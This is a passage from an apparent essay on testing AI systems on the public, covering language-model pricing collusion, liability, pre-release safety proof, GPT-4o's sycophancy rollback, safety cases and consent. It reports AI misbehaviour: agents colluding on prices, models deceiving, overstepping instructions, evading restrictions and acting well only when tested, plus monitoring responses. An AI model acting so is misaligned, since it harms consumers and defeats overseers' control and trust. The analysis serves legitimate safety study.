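Language models weaken the objection about speed because they come already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market as Calvano and colleagues used, with instructions in everyday language to maximise long-run profit. Within 300 periods, the agents were charging more than the competitive price. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices and profits. Repeating the importance of profit led to nearly monopoly profits, while mentioning that lower prices usually sell more led to lower prices that were still above the competitive level.

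The agents kept written plans, some of which warned against starting a price war. The researchers rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plans with one of these warnings and ran it again. Prices came out higher, so the warnings were at least part of the cause. An update in August 2026 reports similar results with the newer GPT-5.2. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would help sellers collude, it answered that it would not, so a cautious shopkeeper would not find the problem by asking.

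Later work has found that this behaviour depends heavily on who the competitors are. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in a simulated market, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. A "patient" agent has instructions to consider long-term profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
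| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Keppo and colleagues suggest that mismatched software may explain why German margins rose only where all stations adopted. This is plausible, but nobody knows which programs those stations used. Variety in software does not always keep prices down. A large and a small version of the same model still set prices 21% above the competitive level, with the larger one leading. Fish and colleagues also found high prices when the two firms used different kinds of pricing agent.

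The way a firm sets up the model can also affect prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues studied sellers of identical goods in a market where the cheapest seller gets every sale. Agents that read the full price history and chose a new price every period could keep prices high when competing against copies of themselves. Agents that saw only a summary, and chose a set of probabilities for different prices every 25 periods, moved towards competitive prices. An inspector who examined only the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

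Bichler and colleagues also provide the best evidence against general alarm. They paired seven conventional learning methods in all 28 possible ways, and 25 of the pairings ended near the competitive price. Q-learning was not among the seven, and Calvano and colleagues found that it kept profits high even when the goods were perfect substitutes. The risk therefore seems to depend on the learning method. All the language-model results come from simulations with a few sellers, and Keppo and colleagues say that real use is too recent for large-scale public data to exist.

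If several firms rely on one supplier, their software may make similar choices. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, analyse how two sellers' use of the same pre-trained model can help them collude. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) argues more broadly that programs trained on similar data can reduce competition because their predictions move together. Michael Clements of the US Government Accountability Office told Fortune that financial traders who depend on a few AI providers could end up buying or selling together.

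### Trials of whole markets

A trial that could detect these effects would have to assign software to whole markets. A researcher might randomly assign towns to have none, one or all of their petrol stations equipped with it. Assad and colleagues approximated this comparison retrospectively, without random assignment. The trial's sample size would be the number of towns rather than the number of drivers, and towns close enough to share customers would still affect each other. If the software does raise prices, drivers in some towns would pay more for the duration of the test.

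A cheaper first step is to test the software against other programs in a simulator. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could do this before firms use a program, and Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts could obtain a suspect program and test it in a copy of its market. Courts cannot test human cartels this way because they cannot rerun a manager's decisions.

Such a test is better at finding danger than at ruling it out. If a program repeatedly punishes price cuts in a realistic simulation, a regulator has good reason to delay its release. A competitive result is less informative, because a different rival, a longer memory or a reworded instruction might change it. Testers should try many combinations of these conditions, including several copies of the same program, and keep checking prices after release.

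### How liability changes the amount of experimentation

Someone has to bear the losses when a live test goes wrong, and this affects how many tests a developer runs. Luppi and Parisi, in *The Economics of Evolutionary Programming*, study programs that improve through random changes to their own code, which they call mutations. They treat each mutation tried in real use as an experiment. A good one benefits everyone who uses the program afterwards, while a bad one may hurt whoever encounters it during the test. The expected value to society of testing $n$ mutations is

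$$E(n) = p^n R(n) - n(1-p)\gamma H - C(n)$$

where $p$ is the chance that a mutation is an improvement, $R$ the long-term reward, $\gamma$ the chance that an inferior mutation causes harm, $H$ the size of that harm and $C$ the developer's costs. Testing should stop when one more mutation would add more expected cost than benefit.

The developer makes a different calculation. Suppose that it captures a share $g$ of the reward and pays for a share $\ell$ of the harm. Its expected profit is

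$$\pi(n) = g\,p^n R(n) - \ell\,n(1-p)\gamma H - C(n)$$

The two calculations agree if $g$ and $\ell$ are both 1. The developer experiments too much if it keeps the rewards but escapes liability, and too little if it pays for all the harm but captures only part of the reward.

The term $p^n$ is questionable because, taken literally, it is the chance that all $n$ mutations succeed, and a developer may need only one to succeed. The main argument does not depend on this term. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five rounds of testing would bring society expected benefits of €100,000, €60,000, €40,000, €20,000 and €10,000. Each round costs the developer €15,000 and causes €20,000 of expected harm to others. Society gains from the first three rounds, because the benefit of each exceeds the €35,000 total of cost and harm.

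| Share of benefits the developer keeps | Share of harm it pays for | Rounds it runs |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 3 |
| All | None | 4 |
| Half | All | 1 |
| Half | None | 3 |
| None | None | 0 |

The fourth row illustrates Luppi and Parisi's most contentious conclusion. If developers can't capture enough of the benefit, limiting their liability may be a second-best way to encourage useful experiments. Luppi and Parisi think patents protect these programs poorly because mutations are often small and derivative, and occur faster than the patent office can act. But the case for limiting liability is much weaker when a company can profit from an improvement by keeping it secret on its own computers, as an online platform can with a better ranking model.

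The model also leaves out how carefully developers test. It fixes the chance and size of harm, so a developer can change only the number of experiments. In practice, a developer could also screen mutations in a simulator first or try them on fewer people. Liability for accidents gives it a financial reason to take these precautions, even if it runs the same number of experiments.

Automation makes liability more important. If AI agents cut the cost of a round in the example from €15,000 to €5,000, three rounds would still be best for society, but a developer that kept all the benefits and paid for none of the harm would run all five. In Luppi and Parisi's extreme case, where another test costs such a developer nothing, the developer keeps testing indefinitely.

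### Who pays when a live test fails

Luppi and Parisi want people to join field tests voluntarily, after learning the risks, and propose three ways to pay them. A developer could pay every participant in advance for accepting the risk, pay only those who suffer harm, or combine a small advance payment with compensation for harm. Compensation should cover only the loss beyond what the existing program would have caused, so that the developer does not pay for accidents that would have happened anyway.

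That loss may be difficult to prove because mutations are random and an accident may also depend on the user, other software and the surroundings. A developer could help by recording which version each person received, but this would not be enough to prove that the version caused the harm.

Compensating people for higher prices is harder still. In the two-station example, a driver who buys 40 litres pays an extra €1.60, too little to justify a lawsuit, and never agreed to take part. It is also unclear which station should pay. The first to install the program did no lasting harm by itself, and margins rose only when the second installed it too. A rule that charged each firm for the harm its own decision added would make the second station pay for all of it, although both programs were necessary to raise margins. Luppi and Parisi's model does not cover this case, because it considers one producer's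 mutations at a time. Clark and Ershov add that in most jurisdictions a firm does not break competition law merely by deciding on its own to adopt pricing software. Unless someone could show more than independent adoption, the drivers would bear the loss.

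## The argument for proving safety before public release

People who lose money or come to harm in a live test may have no practical way to get compensation. This strengthens the case for requiring developers to show that a system is safe before they release it. Commentators have made that case since ChatGPT appeared, but they disagree about what should be delayed and for how long.

McNamee called for companies to demonstrate safety before release in response to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. The letter, which nearly 3,000 people had signed by then, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. This would have temporarily halted work inside the laboratory as well as releases. McNamee thought a pause would achieve nothing unless companies also found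 a better way to develop products.

In *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (The Hill, 2023), the philosopher Moti Mizrahi compared AI products with medicines. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just called "gradual iterative deployment" the best way to deal with AI's safety problems. Mizrahi imagined a drug company saying the same about a drug with known safety problems, and expected nobody to take the claim seriously. He wants the law to require developers to test their products on informed volunteers in a controlled setting, and show that they are safe and effective, before selling them to everyone.

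United Nations University's *The Great AI Release* draws the line between scientific and civilian use. Scientists check an AI system's output through experiments and peer review, whereas nobody systematically checks what the public does with a chatbot. The essay argues that more money and computing power should have gone to scientific tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Public uses should then have followed in phases, once schools, regulators and fact-checkers were better prepared.

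The common argument has five premises:

1. The harms of a new system are unknown before its release.
2. Release imposes those harms on people who did not choose them.
3. Some of the harms cannot be undone.
4. Contained research can reduce the uncertainty enough.
5. The benefits of waiting for that research exceed the costs.

Therefore, a developer should not release a system until it has proved the system safe. Someone can agree that release is dangerous and still reject this conclusion, because it also depends on contained research working and being worth the delay.

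### Harms that people did not choose and cannot undo

Almost every new technology has unknown effects, so the first premise alone would justify delaying nearly all of them. Fear of the unknown can also direct attention to the wrong dangers. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* discusses the "grey goo" scenario, in which tiny self-copying robots consume all the matter on Earth. Even Eric Drexler, who devised it, has said the scenario is unlikely and other concerns about nanotechnology deserve more attention.

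The argument for proving safety before public release is more convincing when there is a specific reason to expect surprises. There is one for self-generating learning systems, because researchers often cannot tell what a new learning rule will do until they have trained a model with it.

Many harms of AI are already known, however. McNamee pointed to civil rights violations in mortgage lending, job applicant screening and policing. He also reported that some critics of the open letter, including the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, thought its sponsors ignored such harms because they were too focused on the future. Developers need to fix known harms, which take no further research to discover, and Mizrahi is right that releasing the product again does not fix them.

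A defender of release can fairly answer the second premise by saying that nobody has to use a chatbot, but only for risks that users know about and bear themselves. The maintainer whose software project Claude Mythos 5 attacked during AISI's test was not a user, and neither is a driver who pays more because two petrol stations have installed pricing software. Even willing users may not know what they are using. OpenAI did not announce the 2025 update to GPT-4o in advance, because it expected the changes to be subtle.

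Delaying a release also affects people who were not asked. United Nations University lists accessibility tools for disabled users and educational help for underserved communities among the benefits that a complete restriction would have prevented. The second premise therefore implies that a developer cannot justify a release merely by pointing to the number of people who signed up, but not that waiting is fair to everyone else. It is also unclear whether a whole population could give meaningful consent.

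The psychologist Celeste Kidd defends the third premise in *For Chat-Based AI, We Are All Once Again Tech Companies’ Guinea Pigs*, a Wall Street Journal column by Mims (2023). She compares releasing a chatbot to putting a possible carcinogen in the drinking water to see whether it causes cancer. If it does, the harm can't be undone. Her research suggests that people form lasting opinions soon after they encounter a new subject, so a chatbot's false answer at that moment may do lasting damage.

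Software is easier to correct than a water supply, but a correction after release protects only later users. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced disturbing remarks in long conversations in February 2023, the company limited conversations to six questions. Even a small disclosure can be impossible to reverse. In 2026 an OpenAI model under internal test posted a new training method on a public site, despite instructions to share the results only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants in the same public contest had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. No one came to harm, and the method was an improvement, but a dangerous method would have been just as impossible to recall.

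### Collingridge's dilemma and the case for small steps

The fourth premise faces a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, society may depend on it so heavily that it is hard to change.

Those who want proof before release try to learn more about a system early, while the developer can still redesign or abandon it. Release produces better knowledge but can quickly make the system harder to withdraw. Within two weeks of launching the new Bing, Microsoft had given access to more than a million people in 169 countries. It was already adding the chatbot to Skype and to the mobile versions of its browser and search engine while still working out how to stop the chatbot's disturbing answers.

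Some philosophers and political scientists have proposed a way between these options. Karl Popper argued for "piecemeal social engineering", which means trying a change in a limited part of society and learning from the errors before going further. Charles Lindblom thought that policymakers lack the information and mental capacity to plan comprehensively, so they do better by "muddling through" with small changes and correcting them as they go. Aaron Wildavsky argued that trying to prevent every foreseeable risk can leave a society less able to cope with the risks it did not foresee. Collingridge also came to favour small, flexible steps, and blamed several expensive technical failures on the lack of such steps.

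This is a serious objection to the fourth premise, because some effects will remain unknown however long the laboratory work lasts. But it does not support every kind of release. Popper's experiments were limited in size, while ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, according to United Nations University. The size of a step also depends on how much the system can change before anyone checks it. A trial on 1,000 people is small if the model is frozen, but it may not be if the system rewrites its learning rule every night, because by the end of the month those people could be using something that nobody would have agreed to test.

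Laboratory methods have also improved since Collingridge's time. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation uses records of real conversations to predict how a new model will behave after launch. AI Brief (2026) reported that OpenAI had analysed about 1.3 million conversations, with identifying details removed, and that the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the method predicted 10 bad answers in 100,000, an error of that size would mean the true number was about 7 or 15. The method is accurate enough to be useful for common problems, but it depends on earlier releases, because a company with no users would have no conversations to learn from.

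Contained tests can also find enough to justify withholding a model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI decided not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back. The company found these problems without exposing the public to the model. Justifying a release is harder, particularly when a model may recognise that it is being tested.

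### OpenAI's argument for learning from release

For years, OpenAI has defended public release as a safety measure. Altman wrote in February 2023 that "showing these tools to the world early, while still somewhat broken, is critical" to getting enough feedback to improve them. OpenAI made the argument most fully in *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025.

OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, to arrive in one sudden jump. If it did, people could prepare only by practising on the systems they had and treating them with more caution than their abilities deserved. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it initially withheld a language model called GPT-2 for fear of misuse. The company now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. If that is right, the way to make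 the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because public use provides those lessons and gives society time to adapt.

The argument works only if the failures of one system are informative about the next. OpenAI itself warned in the same publication that lessons from earlier models and training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. This warning applies especially to self-generating learning systems, because a result for one version of a learning rule is weak evidence about the next.

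The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI, objects to the argument for a different reason. OpenAI had named "embracing uncertainty" as a principle, and MIRI replies in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, the uncertainty is a reason to wait until someone knows how to build it safely, since people can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone. This seems right for a mistake of that size, but it doesn't tell a developer what to do about a recommendation system or an ordinary chatbot. It is also an argument against building certain systems at all, not only against releasing them.

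OpenAI wrote in 2025 that a model's risks might one day become unacceptable even relative to its benefits. It would then probably test the model in secure settings, and might offer it only to trusted users or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself.

By July 2026, OpenAI had an example of its own. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it repeatedly found ways around restrictions that earlier models had tended to accept. The existing tests had not covered this behaviour. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, since each action could look harmless by itself. When OpenAI recreated some of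 the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. It judged the remaining cases to be of low severity and then restored limited access.

OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and its experience supports this. But the people using the model were its own employees, and the company could watch every session. The case is good evidence for limited, monitored use as a stage between the laboratory and the public. It is much weaker evidence for releasing a system to millions of people in order to find its faults. (Monitoring also has to lead someone to act, which it had not done in time to prevent the Hugging Face break-in.)

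Since the break-in, OpenAI has asked for more evidence earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out a sequence of sandboxed research, closely monitored internal use and external deployment. The company's latest proposal, summarised on 1 December in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), goes further. It would require all the leading laboratories to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of agreed capability thresholds. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI left open where the first threshold should lie and what would count as passing.

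OpenAI now accepts a form of the argument for proving safety first, though it applies the argument to training more capable models and still expects to learn from their use.

### GPT-4o's update of April 2025

Both sides can learn from a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and then withdrew within a week. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had changed it several times since its launch in May 2024. This update made it sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It praised poor ideas and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges. VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas.

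The problem began in training. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, and several reward signals score each answer. One signal may measure whether the answer is correct, for instance, and another whether it follows OpenAI's rules for the model's behaviour. In simplified form, the total reward for an answer $y$ is

$$R(y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(y)$$

where $r_i$ is the score from signal $i$ and $w_i$ is its importance. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after an answer.

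An invented example shows how a change in the weights could change behaviour. Suppose that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user approval has the rest, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. If the main signal's share drops to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, even though nobody decided to reward flattery.

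The update also included changes to the model's use of memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together seemed to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company carried out several checks before the launch:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good, including on behaviour |
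| A/B test on a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI weighed a few testers' impressions against the favourable numbers and chose to launch. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives a figure of 500 million weekly ChatGPT users but not the number who used the faulty version.

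Defenders of iterative deployment see this as an example of the policy working. Public use revealed in days what the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI quickly rolled back the update. OpenAI also learned that many more users were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and decided that concerns about behaviour could block a launch even when the A/B results looked good.

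Those who want proof first can answer that OpenAI did not need the public to discover this problem. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its written rules for its models already discouraged it. The company could have tested for sycophancy before the launch, since it introduced a test afterwards. The testers' unease was also a warning from inside the laboratory. The rollback could not undo any decisions users had made with the model's encouragement.

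The second interpretation is stronger on whether the harm was avoidable. The A/B test was itself a small live trial, and its result was misleading. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just added the same kind of rating to the model's reward, so the test partly measured how well the model had learned to win approval. A larger test with the same measures would have increased confidence in the wrong result.

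The defenders are right that no company will think of every test in advance, but that is a better argument for a slower rollout than for the one that took place. If OpenAI had given the update to 1% of its weekly users, about five million people, the same complaints would probably have emerged.

OpenAI's staff chose GPT-4o's new reward, and the model's weights did not change between updates, so it was not a self-generating learning system. But a system that chose its own reward by looking for higher user ratings could make the same error many times, and might have no testers to notice that something felt wrong.

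### What it costs to wait

The fifth premise compares the harm that testing prevents with the cost of delay. Suppose that a system has a serious flaw with probability $p$, that further contained testing would find and fix it with probability $d$, that a flawed release would cause harm $H$ before somebody stopped it, and that the delay costs $C$. If we ignore false alarms, waiting is worthwhile when

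$$p \times d \times H > C$$

If there is a 5% chance of a flaw, a 50% chance that tests would find it and a delay costs €10 million, the developer should wait if a flawed release would do more than €400 million of harm. If the tests would find the flaw only 10% of the time, perhaps because the model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, the threshold rises to €2 billion. Better tests therefore strengthen the case for waiting, while a fast, complete rollback weakens it by reducing $H$. In MIRI's argument, $H$ is so large that almost any realistic cost of delay would be worth paying, provided that the extra time leads to a solution.

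Delaying a release has drawbacks beyond lost revenue. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, expected chatbots to do a lot of harm but told Mims that it was "better people know they are coming". Sarah Bird of Microsoft described an "enormous urgency" to bring the technology to market before companies that might build it less responsibly. Developers also had a commercial reason to hurry. Lambert explained that competitors without data from real users had to spend up to millions of dollars on substitutes that were not as good. Developers therefore want to learn from the public partly because it lets them improve their products more cheaply than their rivals can.

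Competition is a stronger objection to one company delaying release than to a rule that makes every company wait. A company that delays alone may lose its customers to a less careful rival. United Nations University gives this as one reason why restricting AI to institutions was never practical, along with the publication of open models such as Meta's LLaMA. If the same rule binds every developer, each loses less by waiting, as OpenAI says in its December proposal. Such a rule would still have to apply to developers in other countries and those who publish their models' weights.

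OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face break-in, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also held back its largest planned run until smaller ones had produced more evidence of good behaviour. Its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company described "great cost and delays" to its research. OpenAI accepted these considerable burdens while its competitors kept working, so waiting is clearly possible for at least some weeks. Nobody knows how large the burdens would be if the delay lasted several years.

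The essay from United Nations University suggests that society could have avoided most of the harm by developing scientific uses first. AlphaFold is a weak example because it does one kind of task and scientists can check its predictions against measured protein structures. A general-purpose model that writes code and uses the internet can still be dangerous when a scientist is giving the instructions, and some of the most serious incidents in 2026 happened during research. The essay is more persuasive about preparation. Schools could have planned for AI-written homework before every student had a chatbot, without anyone having to prove that the chatbot was safe.

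### How far AI resembles a drug

Mizrahi's comparison is useful partly because drug testing does not require certainty. Companies usually begin with laboratory and animal studies, then give the drug to a few dozen volunteers to learn about safe doses. A second phase tests it in more patients, often a few hundred. The third compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people. By the rule of three, a harm that appears in none of 3,000 patients could still occur at a rate of one in 1,000. Mizrahi mentions that a fourth phase follows approval, to study a larger population and long-term effects.

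Drug companies therefore also learn from public use, but they cannot skip the earlier phases. Mizrahi's joke about a drug company with a policy of gradual iterative deployment is fair on this point. He goes too far in calling the policy "utterly empty as a safety measure". Watching for harm, stopping when some is found and changing the product is a real safety measure, as the GPT-4o rollback showed.

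The comparison with drugs is less exact when it comes to deciding what to test. A regulator approves a drug for particular conditions and doses, so researchers know which patients to recruit and which outcomes to measure. But people use a general-purpose chatbot for anything they can describe. OpenAI was surprised by how much personal advice people sought from ChatGPT, which suggests that even a careful trial in 2024 might have measured the wrong things.

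A drug also stays the same after its trial. The tablet a pharmacist sells has the same active ingredient as the one tested, and a manufacturer generally needs permission to change it. By contrast, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, all under the same name.

The risks of technology also differ from those of medicine. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* observes that medical risks usually fall on individual patients, and that researchers generally know what kinds of harm are possible even if they are unsure of the odds. A technology can also harm everyone in an area at once, as when a reactor melts down, and some of its possible harms may be ones nobody has thought of. Unlike a patient who can refuse a tablet, a citizen cannot opt out of living in a society where other people use AI to write propaganda.

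These differences make a drug-style trial less informative about AI, but they do not make AI safer. A product whose uses are unlimited, whose contents keep changing and whose effects reach bystanders calls for more caution than a tablet. The differences are therefore a poor reason to drop the requirement, though critics of the comparison sometimes cite them as one. A stronger objection is that if no trial could ever satisfy the requirement, it amounts to a permanent ban. People who want such a ban should argue for it openly.

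### A drug that changes its own formula

A manufacturer could sell a painkiller that has passed all its trials, then let an automatic process adjust the formula each month using patients' ratings of the previous month's version. The manufacturer could point out that every patient took the drug voluntarily and that the average rating kept rising.

It is unclear what the regulator has approved. If it approved the original formula, that approval stopped applying after the first month. The regulator could demand a new trial for each version, but a proper trial takes much longer than a month, so every result would describe a drug no longer on sale. The ratings can't replace trials, because patients might give their highest ratings to a version that contained an opiate, and nothing in the process would rule that version out unless somebody had thought to measure addiction.

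The manufacturer could solve the problem by freezing the formula. Patients would keep taking the approved version while the process ran in the laboratory, and every year or two the company would submit its best new formula for trials. This would be somewhat slower but keep most of the benefit of automatic discovery. A company that uses AI agents to build its next model, then tests and freezes that model before release, follows a similar plan.

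The regulator might also approve the process, if the manufacturer could show what the process can change. A process that can vary only the tablet's coating, within limits enforced by the factory's machines, might need only one approval. Kuaishou's SR-Agent, which can adjust shopping recommendations only within fixed bounds, resembles this case. If the process can add any substance, a long record of good formulas gives limited assurance, because the next one may contain something none of the others did.

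The thought experiment supports proving safety before release more strongly than Mizrahi's original comparison does. It applies to systems that change while people are using them, such as Microsoft's Tay or a ranking system whose agents keep rewriting its reward. It applies less to a chatbot that stays fixed after release, which is closer to an ordinary drug with a very long list of uses.

### Who has to prove what

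The same evidence can justify opposite decisions, depending on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a developer tests a system on 300 people and sees no serious harm. A rule that permits release unless someone shows the system is dangerous would allow the developer to release it, but a rule that requires evidence that fewer than one person in 10,000 will come to serious harm would not. 300 clean results rule out only rates above about 1%, and the developer would need about 30,000 to meet the stricter rule. The permissive rule would also allow release by a developer that ran no tests, so it gives companies a reason not to look for harm.

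According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, argued that the company's March 2025 statement subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This may be a harsh reading, since the company did promise to act before risks had fully materialised. But Brundage identified the right issue, because a developer can praise learning from release without specifying how much evidence should be enough to prevent one.

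There are good reasons to make the developer prove that a system is safe. The developer has access to the model, chooses the tests and profits from the release, while an outsider who suspects a problem may have no means of investigating it. The main counterargument is that the people who would benefit from a useful system have no say when a cautious official delays it. This is a reason to ask for less evidence when the possible harm is small and easy to reverse, but not to make the public prove that a product is dangerous.

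OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 put the burden of proof on the team that wants to train a model. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team must look for gaps in the safety argument and write a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert within a set time, training stops automatically.

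However, everyone with a veto in this procedure works for OpenAI. In November the company began letting outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models and safeguards from inside, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This gives outsiders much better evidence, but an assessor who can publish criticism still has less power than a drug regulator, who can refuse approval.

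A developer cannot prove that a general-purpose system is safe, because no one can list everything people will do with it. Engineers in other dangerous industries aim for something more modest, called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage AI companies to write and share such arguments, and consider using them to judge whether companies comply with future regulation.

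The word "acceptably" makes the standard achievable, but a general-purpose model is used in many contexts. A developer can sometimes avoid this difficulty by showing that the model cannot cause a particular severe harm in any context. For example, a model that cannot find weaknesses in software cannot use them to break into a hospital's computers, whoever gives the instructions. This argument fails once the model becomes capable enough. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The developer of such a model has to argue instead that it will not misuse its abilities, or that safeguards will stop it if it tries, and both claims are much harder to establish. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because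 each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

A safety case can also become invalid. OpenAI's guidelines require the company to have a plan to pause all affected training if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole. If a system rewrites its own learning rule, any rewrite might invalidate its safety case. The developer would have to limit in advance what a rewrite can change, or make the safety case again for each new version before releasing it to the public.

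## Consent and other conditions for experimenting on the public

Showing that a system is acceptably safe does not give a developer permission to try it on people. A surgeon with excellent evidence that an operation is safe still has to ask the patient before performing it. Medical researchers likewise must obtain informed consent.

Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) set out what consent involves in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*. Researchers must explain the study's purpose, what will happen and the risks, including any long-term ones, in language the person understands. The person must have time to ask questions, must agree without pressure, and may leave at any time without penalty.

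Companies that test products often rely on something weaker than informed consent. To use a product, people must accept its long terms of service as a whole, usually before anyone has planned the experiment. Some companies notify people about a test without letting them refuse. Others let people opt out, but they count anyone who misses the notice as willing, and opting out may be hard. *MyChart and a major hospital said I could opt out* (Rosenblat, 2026) describes trying to opt out of health-data sharing at a hospital that uses MyChart, an online patient-records system. The attempt involved a notary and employees who gave wrong information, and the hospital did not follow its own policies.

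### Facebook's emotion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 of its users saw to test whether emotions spread between people who communicate only through posts. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two Cornell University researchers, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in the journal PNAS in 2014. Within two months, the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, questioned in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* whether Facebook had respected the principles of consent.

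Facebook's News Feed already left out many of friends' posts because there were too many to show. In the experiment, it left out extra posts containing positive words for some users, and extra posts containing negative words for others. Each time a user opened the feed, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID number. The post could still appear at another time or on the friend's own page.

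The group shown fewer positive posts and the group shown fewer negative posts needed separate control groups, because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and only 22.4% contained negative ones. A user who lost 10% of the positive posts lost about 4.7% of the whole feed, so the right comparison was a user who lost 4.7% of all posts at random.

Software then counted the emotional words in more than 3 million posts that the users wrote. Among those who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by about 0.1 percentage points compared with the control group, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among those who saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these effects was about 0.02 standard deviations, which is tiny. (Users who saw fewer positive posts also wrote about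 3% less.)

A change can have a tiny average effect and still harm some people. If this one had seriously upset one user in 10,000, that would have been about 15 people in each group of 155,000, too few to alter the average noticeably. The only inclusion requirement the researchers reported was that a person used Facebook in English, and they measured people's words rather than their distress.

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock wrote that all users had accepted Facebook's Data Use Policy when they joined, "constituting informed consent for this research", but this was not informed consent by the ordinary definition. A general policy that people accept on joining cannot explain the purpose and risks of a particular experiment, and users who didn't know about the experiment could not leave it.

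Cornell's review board, which checks the ethics of research on people, decided that the project was outside its responsibility because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. Verma acknowledged that Facebook also did not have to follow the Common Rule, the American government's policy for such research. Verma defended the decision to publish but called it a matter of concern that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out.

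A board might well have allowed the Facebook study without consent. According to Sen and colleagues, American boards can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare, the research would be impracticable otherwise, and participants are told more afterwards where appropriate. The risk to most users was probably small, and warning them could have changed what they wrote. A board could still have asked Facebook to leave out children, watch for distressed users and tell everyone about the study afterwards. Because the project fell outside the rules, nobody had to consider whether to waive consent or which safeguards to ask for.

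### AI accounts on Reddit

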